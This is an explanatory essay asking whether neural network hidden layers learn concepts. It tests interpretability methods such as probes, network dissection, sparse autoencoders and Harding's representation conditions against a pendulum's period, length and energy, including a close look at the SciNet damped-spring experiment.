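# Do the hidden layers of a neural network learn concepts? The case of the pendulum's period

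## What are a hidden layer and an invariant of a pendulum?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. The function turns its inputs into outputs by computing one or more intermediate sets of numbers, called hidden layers. Engineers choose how many numbers a hidden layer has, but not what those numbers stand for. Researchers often claim that some of them come to stand for concepts, such as an edge in a picture or the speed of a ball.

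That claim is hard to check when nobody can define the concept exactly. But a pendulum's length, energy and period (the time for one complete swing, there and back) have precise definitions, and physicists have known for centuries how each depends on the others. Checking a hidden layer against them requires a few terms from computing and mechanics.

### Units, layers and training

Suppose a camera records the position of a pendulum's bob 50 times over five seconds, and a small neural network takes those 50 numbers as input. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger et al., 2020) used an input of this form in one of its experiments on networks with a narrow middle layer.

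The building block of the network is the unit, which many texts call a neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a constant (the weight for that number), adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve σ, the activation function:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{50}x_{50} + b)$$

The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. The curve can simply keep a positive total and replace a negative one with zero. It has to bend somewhere because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without the bend many layers could compute only what one layer can.

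Suppose the 50 weights of one unit trace a wave that repeats every two seconds. If the bob swings in step with this wave, nearly all the products are positive and the activation is large. If the bob swings faster or slower, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The activation therefore depends on the period, but it also depends on when the camera started and on how wide the bob swings, since doubling every position doubles the sum of products. One activation can easily mix several physical quantities.

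A layer is a set of units, and a hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. If the first hidden layer has ten units, each recording produces ten activations, which form a vector, an ordered list of ten numbers. The next layer takes that vector as its input.

Training starts from random weights. For each example the computer compares the network's output with the correct answer and squares the difference; the total over the examples is the loss. It then works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

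$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

This is gradient descent, where 𝓛 is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (Café de Miranda, de Lima and Farias, 2025) demonstrates it on a single unit that fits five readings of velocity against time for a body with constant acceleration. After 100 passes through the data, the error falls to about 10⁻⁷.

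In this plain form, the loss depends only on the output and has no term for what a hidden unit should compute. So if a hidden activation comes to track a pendulum's period, it does so because that helped the network produce accurate outputs.

### The autoencoder and its bottleneck

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, so a person doesn't have to supply the correct answers. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) divides it into an encoder g, which turns the input x into a hidden vector h = g(x), and a decoder f, which turns h back into an approximation of x. Training minimizes the average difference between x and f(g(x)).

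A network trained to reproduce its input can succeed trivially by copying the input straight through. A common remedy is a bottleneck, a hidden layer with very few units through which all information about the input must pass. The quantity that one unit of the bottleneck carries is called a latent variable. Michelucci shows how the bottleneck's width affects the reconstruction of handwritten digits from images of 784 pixels each. With 8 units, the bottleneck is too narrow, and a 4 is reconstructed as a 9. With 16, almost all the reconstructions are legible, and with 64 they are much better.

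Now turn the pendulum network into an autoencoder: 50 inputs, ten units, a bottleneck of one unit, ten more units, 50 outputs. If every unit receives all the numbers from the layer before, this network has 1,091 weights and biases, yet all that the decoder receives about a particular recording is one number. Whether one number is enough depends on how the recordings differ. If every bob starts from rest at the same angle and only the lengths vary, it is enough. If the starting angle varies too, the decoder needs two numbers, and if the camera can start at any point of the swing, three. (In principle one number with unlimited decimals could hold everything; Iten and colleagues exclude that trick by requiring the decoder to be smooth.)

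The network's input matters as much as the width of the bottleneck. Café de Miranda and colleagues also use a single-unit bottleneck for a pendulum, but their network receives one still picture at a time. The only number needed to describe such a picture is the bob's current angle, which changes from frame to frame. The bottleneck can therefore encode each picture perfectly without containing anything that stays constant through the swing. To encode a constant, the network has to receive input that covers a stretch of motion.

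### How long a swing takes

The simple pendulum of the textbooks is a point mass on a weightless rod of length L, without friction. If θ is the angle between the rod and the vertical, in radians, the motion obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The bob accelerates back towards the bottom in proportion to sin θ, and its mass plays no part. For small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ. Put θ in its place and the solution is a plain cosine wave with the period

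$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

which for a one-metre pendulum comes to 2.01 seconds. This formula errs in one direction only. At every amplitude (the largest angle that the bob reaches, θ₀), as *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* points out, it gives too short a time. The sine is the reason. At 90° the angle is 1.57 radians but its sine is only 1, so the real pull towards the bottom is weaker than the approximation assumes. At 170° the sine has dropped to 0.17, and the bob lingers near the top with hardly anything to bring it back.

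The exact period follows from the energy. Reinberger, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *On the trajectory of the nonlinear pendulum*, measure energy in units of mgL, where m is the mass of the bob, and time in units of √(L/g). The energy is then

$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\bar{t}}\right)^2 + 1 - \cos\theta$$

The squared term is the energy of motion and 1 − cos θ the energy of height. A bob that starts from rest at θ₀ has Ē = 1 − cos θ₀. Because Ē never changes, this equation gives the bob's speed at every angle. Divide each tiny step of angle by the speed there, add up the resulting times from the bottom of the swing to θ₀, and the total is a quarter of the period. The whole period is

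$$T = 4\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\;K\!\left(\sqrt{\bar{E}/2}\right), \qquad K(k) = \int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\varphi}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2\varphi}}$$

For a bob released from rest, √(Ē/2) equals sin(θ₀/2). The function K, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, can't be written in elementary functions, but a computer can evaluate it. At k = 0 it equals π/2, which gives the small-swing formula. As k approaches 1, K grows without limit.

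At Ē = 2 the bob has exactly the energy it needs to climb to the top, and it takes forever to get there. With more energy it goes over, and the natural meaning of "period" becomes the time for one full turn. Reinberger and colleagues give a second formula for that case, 2√(2/Ē) K(√(2/Ē)), again in units of √(L/g). For L = 1 m and g = 9.81 m/s² the two formulas yield:

| Motion | Energy Ē | Time for one cycle |
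|---|---|---|
| Very small swings | near 0 | 2.01 s |
| Swing of amplitude 60° | 0.50 | 2.15 s |
| Swing of amplitude 90° | 1.00 | 2.37 s |
| Swing of amplitude 170° | 1.985 | 4.89 s |
| Climbs towards the top without arriving | 2.00 | infinite |
| Just goes over the top | 2.02 | 2.35 s |
| Goes over with energy to spare | 3.00 | 1.06 s |
| Faster still | 4.00 | 0.84 s |

For a given pendulum, the period is a function of the energy. As the energy increases, the period rises slowly, then steeply to infinity at the energy needed to just reach the top, and falls again beyond it. The period determines the energy only if we also know whether the pendulum is swinging back and forth or going over the top, because a period of about 2.36 seconds fits both a swing of nearly 90° and a bob that barely makes it over the top.

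Galileo held that a pendulum's period does not depend on its amplitude. In a letter that appears in *Reception of the New Physics*, he calls it a marvellous property of the pendulum that it makes "all its vibrations, large or small, in equal times". In the familiar story, he timed a chandelier in the cathedral at Pisa with his pulse, and *The Not-so-simple Pendulum* (2014) remarks that a more precise measurement would have shown him the period growing with the swing. He would have needed a good clock, because at an amplitude of 10° a one-metre pendulum takes only about four thousandths of a second longer per swing than the small-swing formula predicts, or less than half a second over a hundred swings. Huygens later proved that a bob keeps equal time at all amplitudes if it follows a cycloid instead of the circular arc of an ordinary pendulum.

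Galileo's other law has held up better, because it is exactly right at any fixed amplitude. IMSS's *Other Propositions*, a page from the museum of the history of science in Florence, quotes his statement in the *Discorsi* that a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length, so a pendulum must be four times as long to take twice the time.

### Three kinds of invariant

An invariant is a quantity that stays the same throughout one motion. The length, the energy and the period all qualify, for different reasons.

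The length is a system parameter, a fixed property of the apparatus. Anybody can measure it with a ruler while the pendulum hangs still.

A pendulum's energy is a conserved quantity, which means it can be calculated from the angle and speed at any instant and stays the same as they change. Physicists also call such a quantity an integral of motion, the term *Particle Motion in Hamiltonian Formalism* (2024) uses in deriving the period from the energy. When a bob is released at 60°, Ē is 0.5, all of it potential energy. At 30°, 0.134 is potential and 0.366 is kinetic. At the bottom, all 0.5 is kinetic.

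A pendulum's period is the time the bob takes to return to the same position with the same velocity, so it is a property of the whole cycle rather than of any single instant. One can measure it by timing a full cycle. One can also calculate it from the bob's position and velocity at a single instant, but only by using the equation of motion, which gives the period from the pendulum's energy and length.

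With friction, a pendulum's length is still an invariant, but its energy and period are not. A real pendulum that nobody pushes loses energy and its swings shrink. If the swings start wide, the period falls towards 2π√(L/g) as they shrink.

### The spring that often stands in for a pendulum

Many computer experiments on "pendulums" use a simpler system, the ideal spring oscillator, which is a mass m on a spring whose pull is proportional to the displacement, however large. Its period is 2π√(m/κ), where κ is the stiffness of the spring. The period does not depend on the amplitude, which Galileo mistakenly believed was also true of the pendulum. If the spring is stretched twice as far, the mass has twice the distance to cover, but the pull is also twice as strong at every corresponding point, so the mass moves twice as fast and takes the same time.

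Replacing sin θ with θ turns the pendulum's equation into the spring's, and the two are easy to confuse. The "damped pendulum" of Iten and colleagues is a damped spring, with the equation of motion mẍ = −κx − bẋ, where x is the displacement, each dot stands for a rate of change and b is the strength of the friction. Café de Miranda and colleagues use the small-angle equation in the first two of their four pendulum examples and the full equation in the other two.

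Substituting a spring for the pendulum changes which invariants a network can find. A spring's period depends only on system parameters, and it stays constant even as weak friction of this kind shrinks the oscillations. A network trained on springs can therefore predict the timing of every future swing without any information about energy or amplitude, whereas a network trained on wide pendulum swings needs such information.

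### Measuring the match: R²

To compare a hidden layer with one of these quantities, researchers need a number for how well they match. The usual one is R². Suppose somebody has recorded a unit's activation for many pendulums and fitted a formula that converts the activation into an estimate of the period. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of (true period} - \text{estimated period)}^2}{\text{sum of (true period} - \text{average period)}^2}$$

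The numerator is the same squared error used in training. The denominator is the squared error from guessing the average period every time. R² is thus the share of the period's variance that the fitted formula accounts for. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

A unit can easily get a high R² for the period even if it encodes only the pendulum's length. Suppose its activation is exactly the length in metres. For four pendulums of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m in small swings, a straight line fitted from the activation to the period reaches an R² of 0.99, although the period actually depends on the square root of the length. For pendulums of 4, 6 and 8 m, the same line gives an R² of about −7.5, far worse than guessing their mean period every time.

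## What would show that a hidden layer has learned a concept?

The claim that hidden layers learn concepts is about as old as the usual method of training them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed how to efficiently compute each weight's effect on the loss, including the weights of hidden units. It says that after training, hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain".

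One of their networks had to tell whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. Training produced a solution with only two hidden units. In each unit, the weights for mirror-image positions have the same size and opposite signs, so a symmetrical row gives a total of zero. The three sizes are in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row gives zero. A negative bias keeps both units off when the total is zero. Any asymmetrical row switches one of them on, and that unit turns the output off. We can therefore prove from the weights that these units detect asymmetry, though such a proof is seldom possible for larger networks.

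A hidden unit can also be useful to a network without representing anything that has a name. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams forced four input patterns through a single hidden unit, an early example of a bottleneck. After training, the unit's activations for the four patterns were 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. These values were just codes for the patterns, which the later layers turned into the right outputs. A bottleneck unit that lets a network reproduce a pendulum's swing might likewise carry a code that matches no quantity in physics.

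### From family trees to labelled units

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) made the stronger claim that a network can find concepts that aren't in its input. He used two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees yield 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was old or who was Italian. The network had to pass each person through six hidden units and then name the relative in question.

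Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and inspected the weights. One of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded the generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer. Hinton compared the result to how chemists arrived at terms such as "acid" and "base", which they could use to state laws. He sidestepped the question of whether the network understands what "old" means by suggesting that one can list the people for whom a unit is active and ask whether that grouping helps to express the regularities.

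He then asked the network about the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Seven out of eight is thin evidence, but it is the right kind, because a memorized list of the 100 facts would not have included these answers. Simple correlations would not have helped either, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer during training.

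Three decades later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of units. They worked with image networks, in which a hidden unit produces a whole map of activations, one for each region of the picture. Their test images came with human labels for 1,197 concepts, mostly outlined pixel by pixel: objects, parts, materials, colours and so on. For each unit they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the outlines of each concept:

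$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both the marked regions and the outlines}}{\text{area inside either}}$$

A unit counted as a detector of, say, lamps if this score exceeded 0.04. That threshold is low, since a unit can exceed it even when most of the area it marks lies outside any lamp. Among units that people had already found interpretable, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last layer tested and 37 per cent in the first.

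Even a good label for a unit doesn't show that the network depends on it. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) cites evidence that clearly interpretable units may contribute little to a network's accuracy. Its proposed explanation is that when a researcher switches off one of these units, many others in the same layer make up for the loss.

### Units, directions, sparse features and curves

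A layer of 256 units turns every input into a point in a 256-dimensional space. The whole space can't be the concept of period, so anyone who says the layer has learned that concept needs to say what in the space represents it.

The simplest way a hidden layer could represent a concept is in a single unit. The next simplest is in a direction, which means a weighted sum of activations. Suppose one unit's activation equals a pendulum's period plus its amplitude, and another's equals the period minus the amplitude. Neither activation alone gives the period, but half their sum does.

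Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that single units are not special. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, and then the images that scored highest on a random weighted sum of units. Both sets looked equally coherent. In a network that read handwritten digits, for example, the images for one random sum shared a round stroke at the top. They concluded that the meaning resides in the space of the units' activations as a whole.

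Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. This is better evidence than Szegedy and colleagues had, because it comes from scores over a whole set of images, whereas they looked at the top few images and judged by eye. But the rotation doesn't change what the network can do, since the next layer's weights can undo it and keep every output the same. We therefore can't tell from a pendulum network's accuracy whether one unit represents the period or twenty represent it together, so a search has to cover directions as well as units.

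*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the quantities that a layer encodes features, and treats directions as the normal way to encode them. A layer may encode more features than it has units, which is called superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that the features then outnumber the directions that can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap. Take two units and three features, whose directions point 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. An activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the error. If the first two are present together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together, as with lamps and bicycle wheels. Every pendulum has a length,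 an energy and a period, so there is less reason to expect superposition for these.

Researchers try to separate superposed features with a sparse autoencoder, which takes a layer's activations as its input and usually has a hidden layer much wider than that input. Training keeps all but a few of its hidden units at zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each hidden unit will then respond to something specific enough for the unit to serve as a concept detector (*The SuperActivator Mechanism*, 2025).

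Results from 2026 are mixed on whether a single sparse feature matches a concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured how well sparse features picked out 15 known categories of images and sentences. With one common design, ReLU, 13 of the 15 needed several features together for the best score. A second design, Top-K, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. When it was added to the comparison, a single Top-K feature gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15. So whether a concept appears as one feature or several depends partly on the design used. Klotz and Dantas (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that groups of features matched human-labelled concepts better than single features did. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) shows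 an image with separate features for "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl". *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) cites a paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) titled *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. A sparse feature that seems to track a pendulum's period would need the same checks as an ordinary unit.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts single units, directions and sparse features under one definition because each yields one number per input. But a quantity can also lie along a curve or on a curved surface, a possibility that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) raises in its title. To predict where a pendulum's bob will be after five seconds, for example, a network has to compute how far through its cycle the bob will be by then. It might store this as a point on a circle, with one unit for the cosine and another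 for the sine. As the period goes from 2 to 3 seconds, the point travels about five sixths of the way round, so every period in that range has its own place on the circle. But any weighted sum of the two activations rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, so none rises steadily with the period. A linear probe would therefore do poorly on this layer, even though the two activations determine the period exactly.

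### Three conditions for a representation

Engineers often call any hidden activation a representation, but philosophers require a representation to do more than carry information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a tree's rings carry information about its age, although no part of the tree needs to read them. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) adds that a representation, unlike information in this sense, can be false.

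Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into experiments. The paper is about language models, but its framework applies to any network that can be split at a hidden layer into an upstream part that produces the activations and a downstream part that turns them into an output. Harding proposes three conditions for saying that the activations represent a property.

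**Information.** The activations must carry information about the property. In symbols, with Z for the property and h for the activations,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Suppose we sort pendulums into four equally common classes of period, so that H(Z) is 2 bits. We fit a probe and test it on new pendulums. Its average loss there can't, apart from sampling error, be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. If the loss is 0.5 bits, the layer carries at least 1.5 bits about the class. Harding therefore counts the condition as met if somebody can find a successful probe.

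**Use.** The downstream part must use that information for its task. To test this, researchers remove the information about the property from the activations and leave all other information intact. The output should then get worse in the expected way. In an example Harding takes from a referee, a language model gives "is" a 99 per cent probability of following "the man with the children", and "are" 1 per cent. Removing only the information about singular and plural should move each to about 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was" instead, the removal has damaged something else. For a pendulum network, removing the information about the period should spoil the timing of the swings it forecasts but not their width.

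**Misrepresentation.** The activations must be able to represent something incorrectly. Suppose a network's forecast lags behind the real bob because the layer stores a period of 2.2 seconds when the true period is 2.0. Changing the stored value to 2.0 should correct the lag. Harding's reason for this condition is that representations should help explain a network's failures as well as its successes.

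The third condition, that a representation can be wrong, is the disputed one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close relatives of the first two but rejects the third, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, treats the possibility of error as crucial and doubts that mutual information can supply it, since a correlation has no standard of right and wrong. Harding takes the standard from the task. A stored value is wrong if it leads the network to treat the input as something it isn't, which usually makes the output worse. The condition is useful even to someone who doubts that it belongs in a definition, because anyone who calls a pendulum network's stored value wrong must first say which quantity it is supposed to be. Harding offers the three conditions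 as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

On most accounts, a concept is more than a representation. Some philosophers hold that concepts are mental representations that people combine into thoughts. Others hold that having a concept means being able to do certain things, such as sort things correctly and draw the right conclusions about them. In conceptual role semantics, which Harding discusses briefly, a representation gets its content from the part it plays in the whole system. Hinton described a similar idea in 1986, that a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts. Somebody who has the concept of a period can connect it with frequency, the length of the rod and a clock that runs slow, whereas a number used in a single calculation has few such connections.

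### An untrained network, a thermometer and a lookup table

Harding's conditions are easier to judge on cases where we already know what the answer should be.

The hidden layers of an untrained network with random weights can easily carry information about the period, because the input does. If every bob starts from rest at 5°, the angle 0.3 seconds later is enough to determine the period of any pendulum longer than about 10 centimetres, because the further the bob has moved, the shorter the period. A few random weighted sums of the recorded positions will generally preserve this information. An untrained layer can therefore meet the first condition, but it fails the second because the network performs no task that depends on this information. Decoding the period from a layer is thus weak evidence of learning, and probes need controls.

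A thermometer on a wall also carries information, but by itself it too fails the condition of use. Connecting it to a heater makes a thermostat, which uses the reading to switch the heater on and off. If sunlight falls on the thermometer, the reading is too high for the room and the heater stays off when it should be on. Correcting the reading starts the heater. The thermostat meets all three conditions for temperature, but hardly anybody would say it has the concept of temperature, because it can do only one thing with the reading.

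A lookup table can also meet every condition. Suppose a program stores 1,000 recordings of pendulums with their periods, and uses the stored periods to compute its forecasts. Harding treats a task as a finite set of inputs, so those 1,000 recordings could be the whole task. Anyone could then read off the periods, erasing one would spoil a forecast, and correcting a misprint would repair one. But the program could not make a forecast for a recording that isn't in the table.

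The thermostat and the table call for a further test, of what the system can do outside its original task. Another is needed because Harding's conditions apply to one named property at a time, and several properties may vary together. These are the four tests for a pendulum's period, each with a case that it rules out:

| Test | What a researcher has to show | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe reads the period from the layer for pendulums that were not used to fit it | A bottleneck that receives one still picture at a time |
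| Used | Changing the stored period changes the output as a real change of period would | An untrained network |
| The right quantity | The stored value follows the period even where period, length and energy come apart | A unit that stores the length |
| Applicable to new questions | The stored period helps to answer questions outside the training task | A thermostat (for temperature); a lookup table |

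A network can pass the first test and fail all the others. It can also pass the first two by storing a quantity other than the period. If all the pendulums in an experiment make small swings, a probe can read the period from a unit that stores only the length, as in the R² example of the first section. Changing that unit's value will shift the timing of the forecasts just as a change of period would. An intervention cannot separate the two quantities by changing one and holding the other constant, because in that experiment neither varies without the other.

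### Two pendulums with the same period

To separate the period from the length, an experiment needs wide swings. By the exact formula, a pendulum that swings to 60° takes 1.073 times as long as it does in small swings. Shortening the rod can cancel this. Since the period grows with the square root of the length, the rod has to shrink by a factor of 1.073², from 1 metre to 0.868. Combining the two lengths with two amplitudes gives four pendulums (for g = 9.81 m/s², with Ē the energy in units of mgL):

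| Pendulum | Length | Amplitude | Energy Ē | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 5° | 0.004 | 2.01 s |
| B | 0.868 m | 60° | 0.500 | 2.01 s |
| C | 0.868 m | 5° | 0.004 | 1.87 s |
| D | 1 m | 60° | 0.500 | 2.15 s |

A unit that represents the period must respond alike to A and B, and differently to C and D. A unit that stores the length responds alike to A and D, and one that stores Ē responds alike to A and C. C and D are needed because a unit whose activation never changes would also respond alike to A and B.

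The test is demanding because the recordings of A and B look so different. B's swings are twelve times as wide, so the hidden unit from the first section, whose weights trace a wave, would respond about twelve times as strongly to B. To treat the two alike, the network has to cancel the effect of amplitude on the size of the signal but keep its effect on the timing. The network could store the frequency or the square of the period just as well as the period in seconds, because each determines the period and nothing more.

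A unit can have the same activation for two pendulums of equal period by accident. For example, a unit whose activation is the length in metres plus 0.266 times Ē gives 1.001 for both A and B, though the sum has no physical significance. Rods of 0.966 m at 30°, 0.718 m at 90° and 0.531 m at 120° also have a period of 2.01 seconds, but the unit gives only 0.93 for the rod at 120°. A convincing test therefore compares many pendulums of equal period over a wide range of amplitudes, then repeats the comparison at other periods.

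This test isn't possible with a spring oscillator. Without friction, two springs with the same ratio of mass to stiffness move identically if they start identically. A network given only their positions receives the same input for both, so it must respond to both in the same way, whatever it has learned. Comparing two springs with equal periods but different starting amplitudes can show whether a unit ignores amplitude, but a pendulum's period depends on amplitude.

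## Do networks with a narrow middle layer find the pendulum's period?

Iten and colleagues tested their network, SciNet, on four physics problems, starting with a damped pendulum. They report that two of its latent variables store the pendulum's frequency and damping. Frequency is the number of swings per unit of time, so a network that stores it also stores the period in another form. But their pendulum is really a damped spring, and their paper calls the same latent variable the frequency in one place and the spring constant in another. To find out which name is correct, we have to look at how the network works and what data it received.

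### A network that answers questions

SciNet has to answer a question about its input, whereas an autoencoder has to reproduce the whole input. SciNet's encoder turns an observation, such as 50 recorded positions, into a few latent variables. The decoder receives these variables and a question, and outputs an answer. For the pendulum, the question is a time and the answer is the position of the bob at that time. Each training example contains a recording, a time and the correct position.

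The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on whatever the decoder might need to answer a question about any time. It can leave out anything in the recording that no question depends on. Iten and colleagues compare this with a physicist who condenses an experiment into a few parameters and must later answer questions from those parameters alone.

The network for the pendulum has an encoder with hidden layers of 500 and 100 units, a bottleneck of three units, and a decoder with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Nothing in this structure is specific to springs or oscillations.

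### The cost function

SciNet is a modified variational autoencoder, a type of network that adds random noise to its latent variables during training. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. The computer then draws a random number ε from the standard bell curve and gives the decoder the value z = μ + σε. If a is the correct answer and â the network's answer, the cost of one example is, apart from a constant,

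$$C = (\hat a - a)^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln\sigma_i^2\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The rest is a penalty on the latent variables, weighted by the constant β. The μ² term discourages large values. Without it, the network could spread its values so widely that the noise no longer mattered. The logarithm penalizes high precision, meaning a small σ, and the σ² term stops the noise from growing without limit.

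The penalty on a unit is smallest when μ is always 0 and σ is always 1, but the unit then passes on pure noise, which doesn't help the decoder. If instead the means vary over the pendulums with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and σ is 0.1, the penalty before multiplying by β rises by about 2.3. With β = 0.001, the value for the pendulum experiment, this adds 0.0023 to the loss, as much as a forecast that is 5 centimetres off. Training therefore tends to shut down any unit that adds more to the loss through its penalty than it removes by improving the forecasts.

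The penalty also affects how the network divides information among the units. Iten and colleagues show that the penalty, averaged over the data, is at least as large as a measure of the statistical dependence between the latent variables. Two variables are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. Lowering the penalty therefore pushes the network to store independently varying quantities in separate units.

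### How many numbers does the network need?

SciNet needs at least as many latent variables as there are degrees of freedom that the questions can reveal. The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions, for example with springs that differ in stiffness κ and friction b. We ask for the position after 1 second and after 1.5 seconds. For the range of springs in the experiment, the two answers together determine κ and b. If we plot each pair of answers as a point, the points fill an area of the plane.

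Suppose the bottleneck had only one unit. As the unit's value varied, the decoder's pair of answers would trace a curve. A smooth curve has no area, so it would miss almost all of the patch, and the network would give wrong answers for almost all springs. The general proof replaces the patch with an n-dimensional set and the curve with a set of fewer dimensions, whose n-dimensional volume is zero by Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth functions. The proof requires a smooth decoder because some infinitely jagged curves fill a square.

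The argument gives the number of latent variables but not what they are. Even the number depends on the questions as well as the apparatus. If every question asked for the position after 1 second, that position would be the only latent variable needed, and no one would find a spring constant in the bottleneck.

Iten and colleagues used qubits, the simplest quantum systems, to check whether a network needs one bottleneck unit for each number that describes a system's state. It takes two numbers to describe the state of one qubit and six to describe the state of a pair. When they trained networks with bottlenecks of different widths to predict measurements on qubits, the error dropped as the bottleneck grew to two units for one qubit and to six for a pair. When the input measurements were not enough to determine the state, the error stayed high at every width.

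Going from two units to three also gave a small improvement, which the paper attributes to one of the two numbers being an angle. An angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, and a network can only compute continuous functions, so a single unit can't give every angle its own value without a jump. If recordings of a pendulum could begin at any point in its swing, the phase would likewise need two units, although it is only one degree of freedom.

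### The damped spring

In the pendulum experiment, every mass is 1 kg and every oscillation begins with an amplitude of 1 metre and the same phase. The stiffness κ varies from 5 to 10 kg/s² and the friction b from 0.5 to 1 kg/s. The network receives 50 positions from the first 5 seconds and is then asked about times up to 10 seconds. If we ignore friction's slight effect on the timing, the periods lie between 1.99 and 2.81 seconds, so each recording covers roughly two cycles. Iten and colleagues simulated 95,000 examples for training and 5,000 for testing.

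The typical (root mean square) error of the answers was below 2 per cent of the initial amplitude. A network that always answered "zero" would have an error of about 27 per cent, if the questions are spread evenly over the 10 seconds, so SciNet clearly learned to forecast the motion. But the low error is only weak evidence that it timed the late swings correctly. After 10 seconds the amplitude has shrunk to 8 centimetres for the weakest friction and to less than 1 centimetre for the strongest, so even a badly timed forecast would produce only a small error at that point.

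The activation of the first latent unit was almost linear in b and hardly changed with κ. The activation of the second depended only on κ, again almost linearly. The third stayed close to zero for every spring. The network therefore used two of its three latent units, the number that the dimension argument requires.

A bottleneck also provides some evidence that the network uses the information it stores. The decoder doesn't receive the recording, so if it correctly forecasts different motions for a stiff spring and a soft one, the information that distinguishes them must have come through the latent variables.

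### Stiffness, frequency or period?

Iten and colleagues say in the main text of their paper that SciNet stores the frequency and the damping factor, but in the appendix they say that it stores κ and b. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (Alhousseini, Chemissany and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, repeats the second version. The difference matters because κ determines both the frequency and the period. A claim that the network has found one of these three quantities should mean more than that it has found something from which all three follow.

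With a mass of 1 kg and no friction, the angular frequency ω (2π divided by the period) is √κ, so the period is 2π/√κ. The table shows both quantities over the range of the experiment. The last column gives the R² of the best straight-line fit to each as a function of κ, with κ spread evenly from 5 to 10.

| Quantity | κ = 5 | κ = 7.5 | κ = 10 | R² of a straight line in κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring constant (kg/s²) | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 1 |
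| Angular frequency (rad/s) | 2.24 | 2.74 | 3.16 | 0.998 |
| Period (s) | 2.81 | 2.29 | 1.99 | 0.982 |

A plot of the frequency against κ is therefore almost straight. In the middle of the range, it deviates from the line between its end points by 4 per cent of its total rise, which is very hard to see. The period deviates by 13 per cent, which a careful reader might notice on a plot, but the paper's description, "almost linearly", could still fit it.

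There is another reason not to read much into a straight line. For a given amount of information, the penalty in the cost function is smallest when a unit's values, taken over all the springs, form a bell curve. An even spread of κ is not a bell curve, so the network can reduce the penalty by stretching the two ends of the scale. The ideal amount of stretching depends only on where a spring ranks among the others. Ranking the springs by stiffness or by frequency gives the same order, and ranking them by period reverses it, so the penalty does not favor any of the three. A straight line in κ would fit even this stretched scale with an R² of about 0.95.

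Friction offers a small opening. It slows the oscillation slightly, and for a mass of 1 kg the exact angular frequency is

$$\omega = \sqrt{\kappa - b^2/4}$$

A spring with κ = 5 and b = 0.5 has the same frequency, 2.22 rad/s, as one with κ = 5.19 and b = 1. The two springs are a smaller-scale version of the equal-period pendulums in the previous section. A unit that stores the frequency should respond the same way to both springs, while a unit that stores κ should respond differently. But the two values of κ differ by only 4 per cent of the range. The finding that the second unit depends only on κ is therefore only slight evidence that it stores κ, since a difference this small could easily be missed in the published surface plots.

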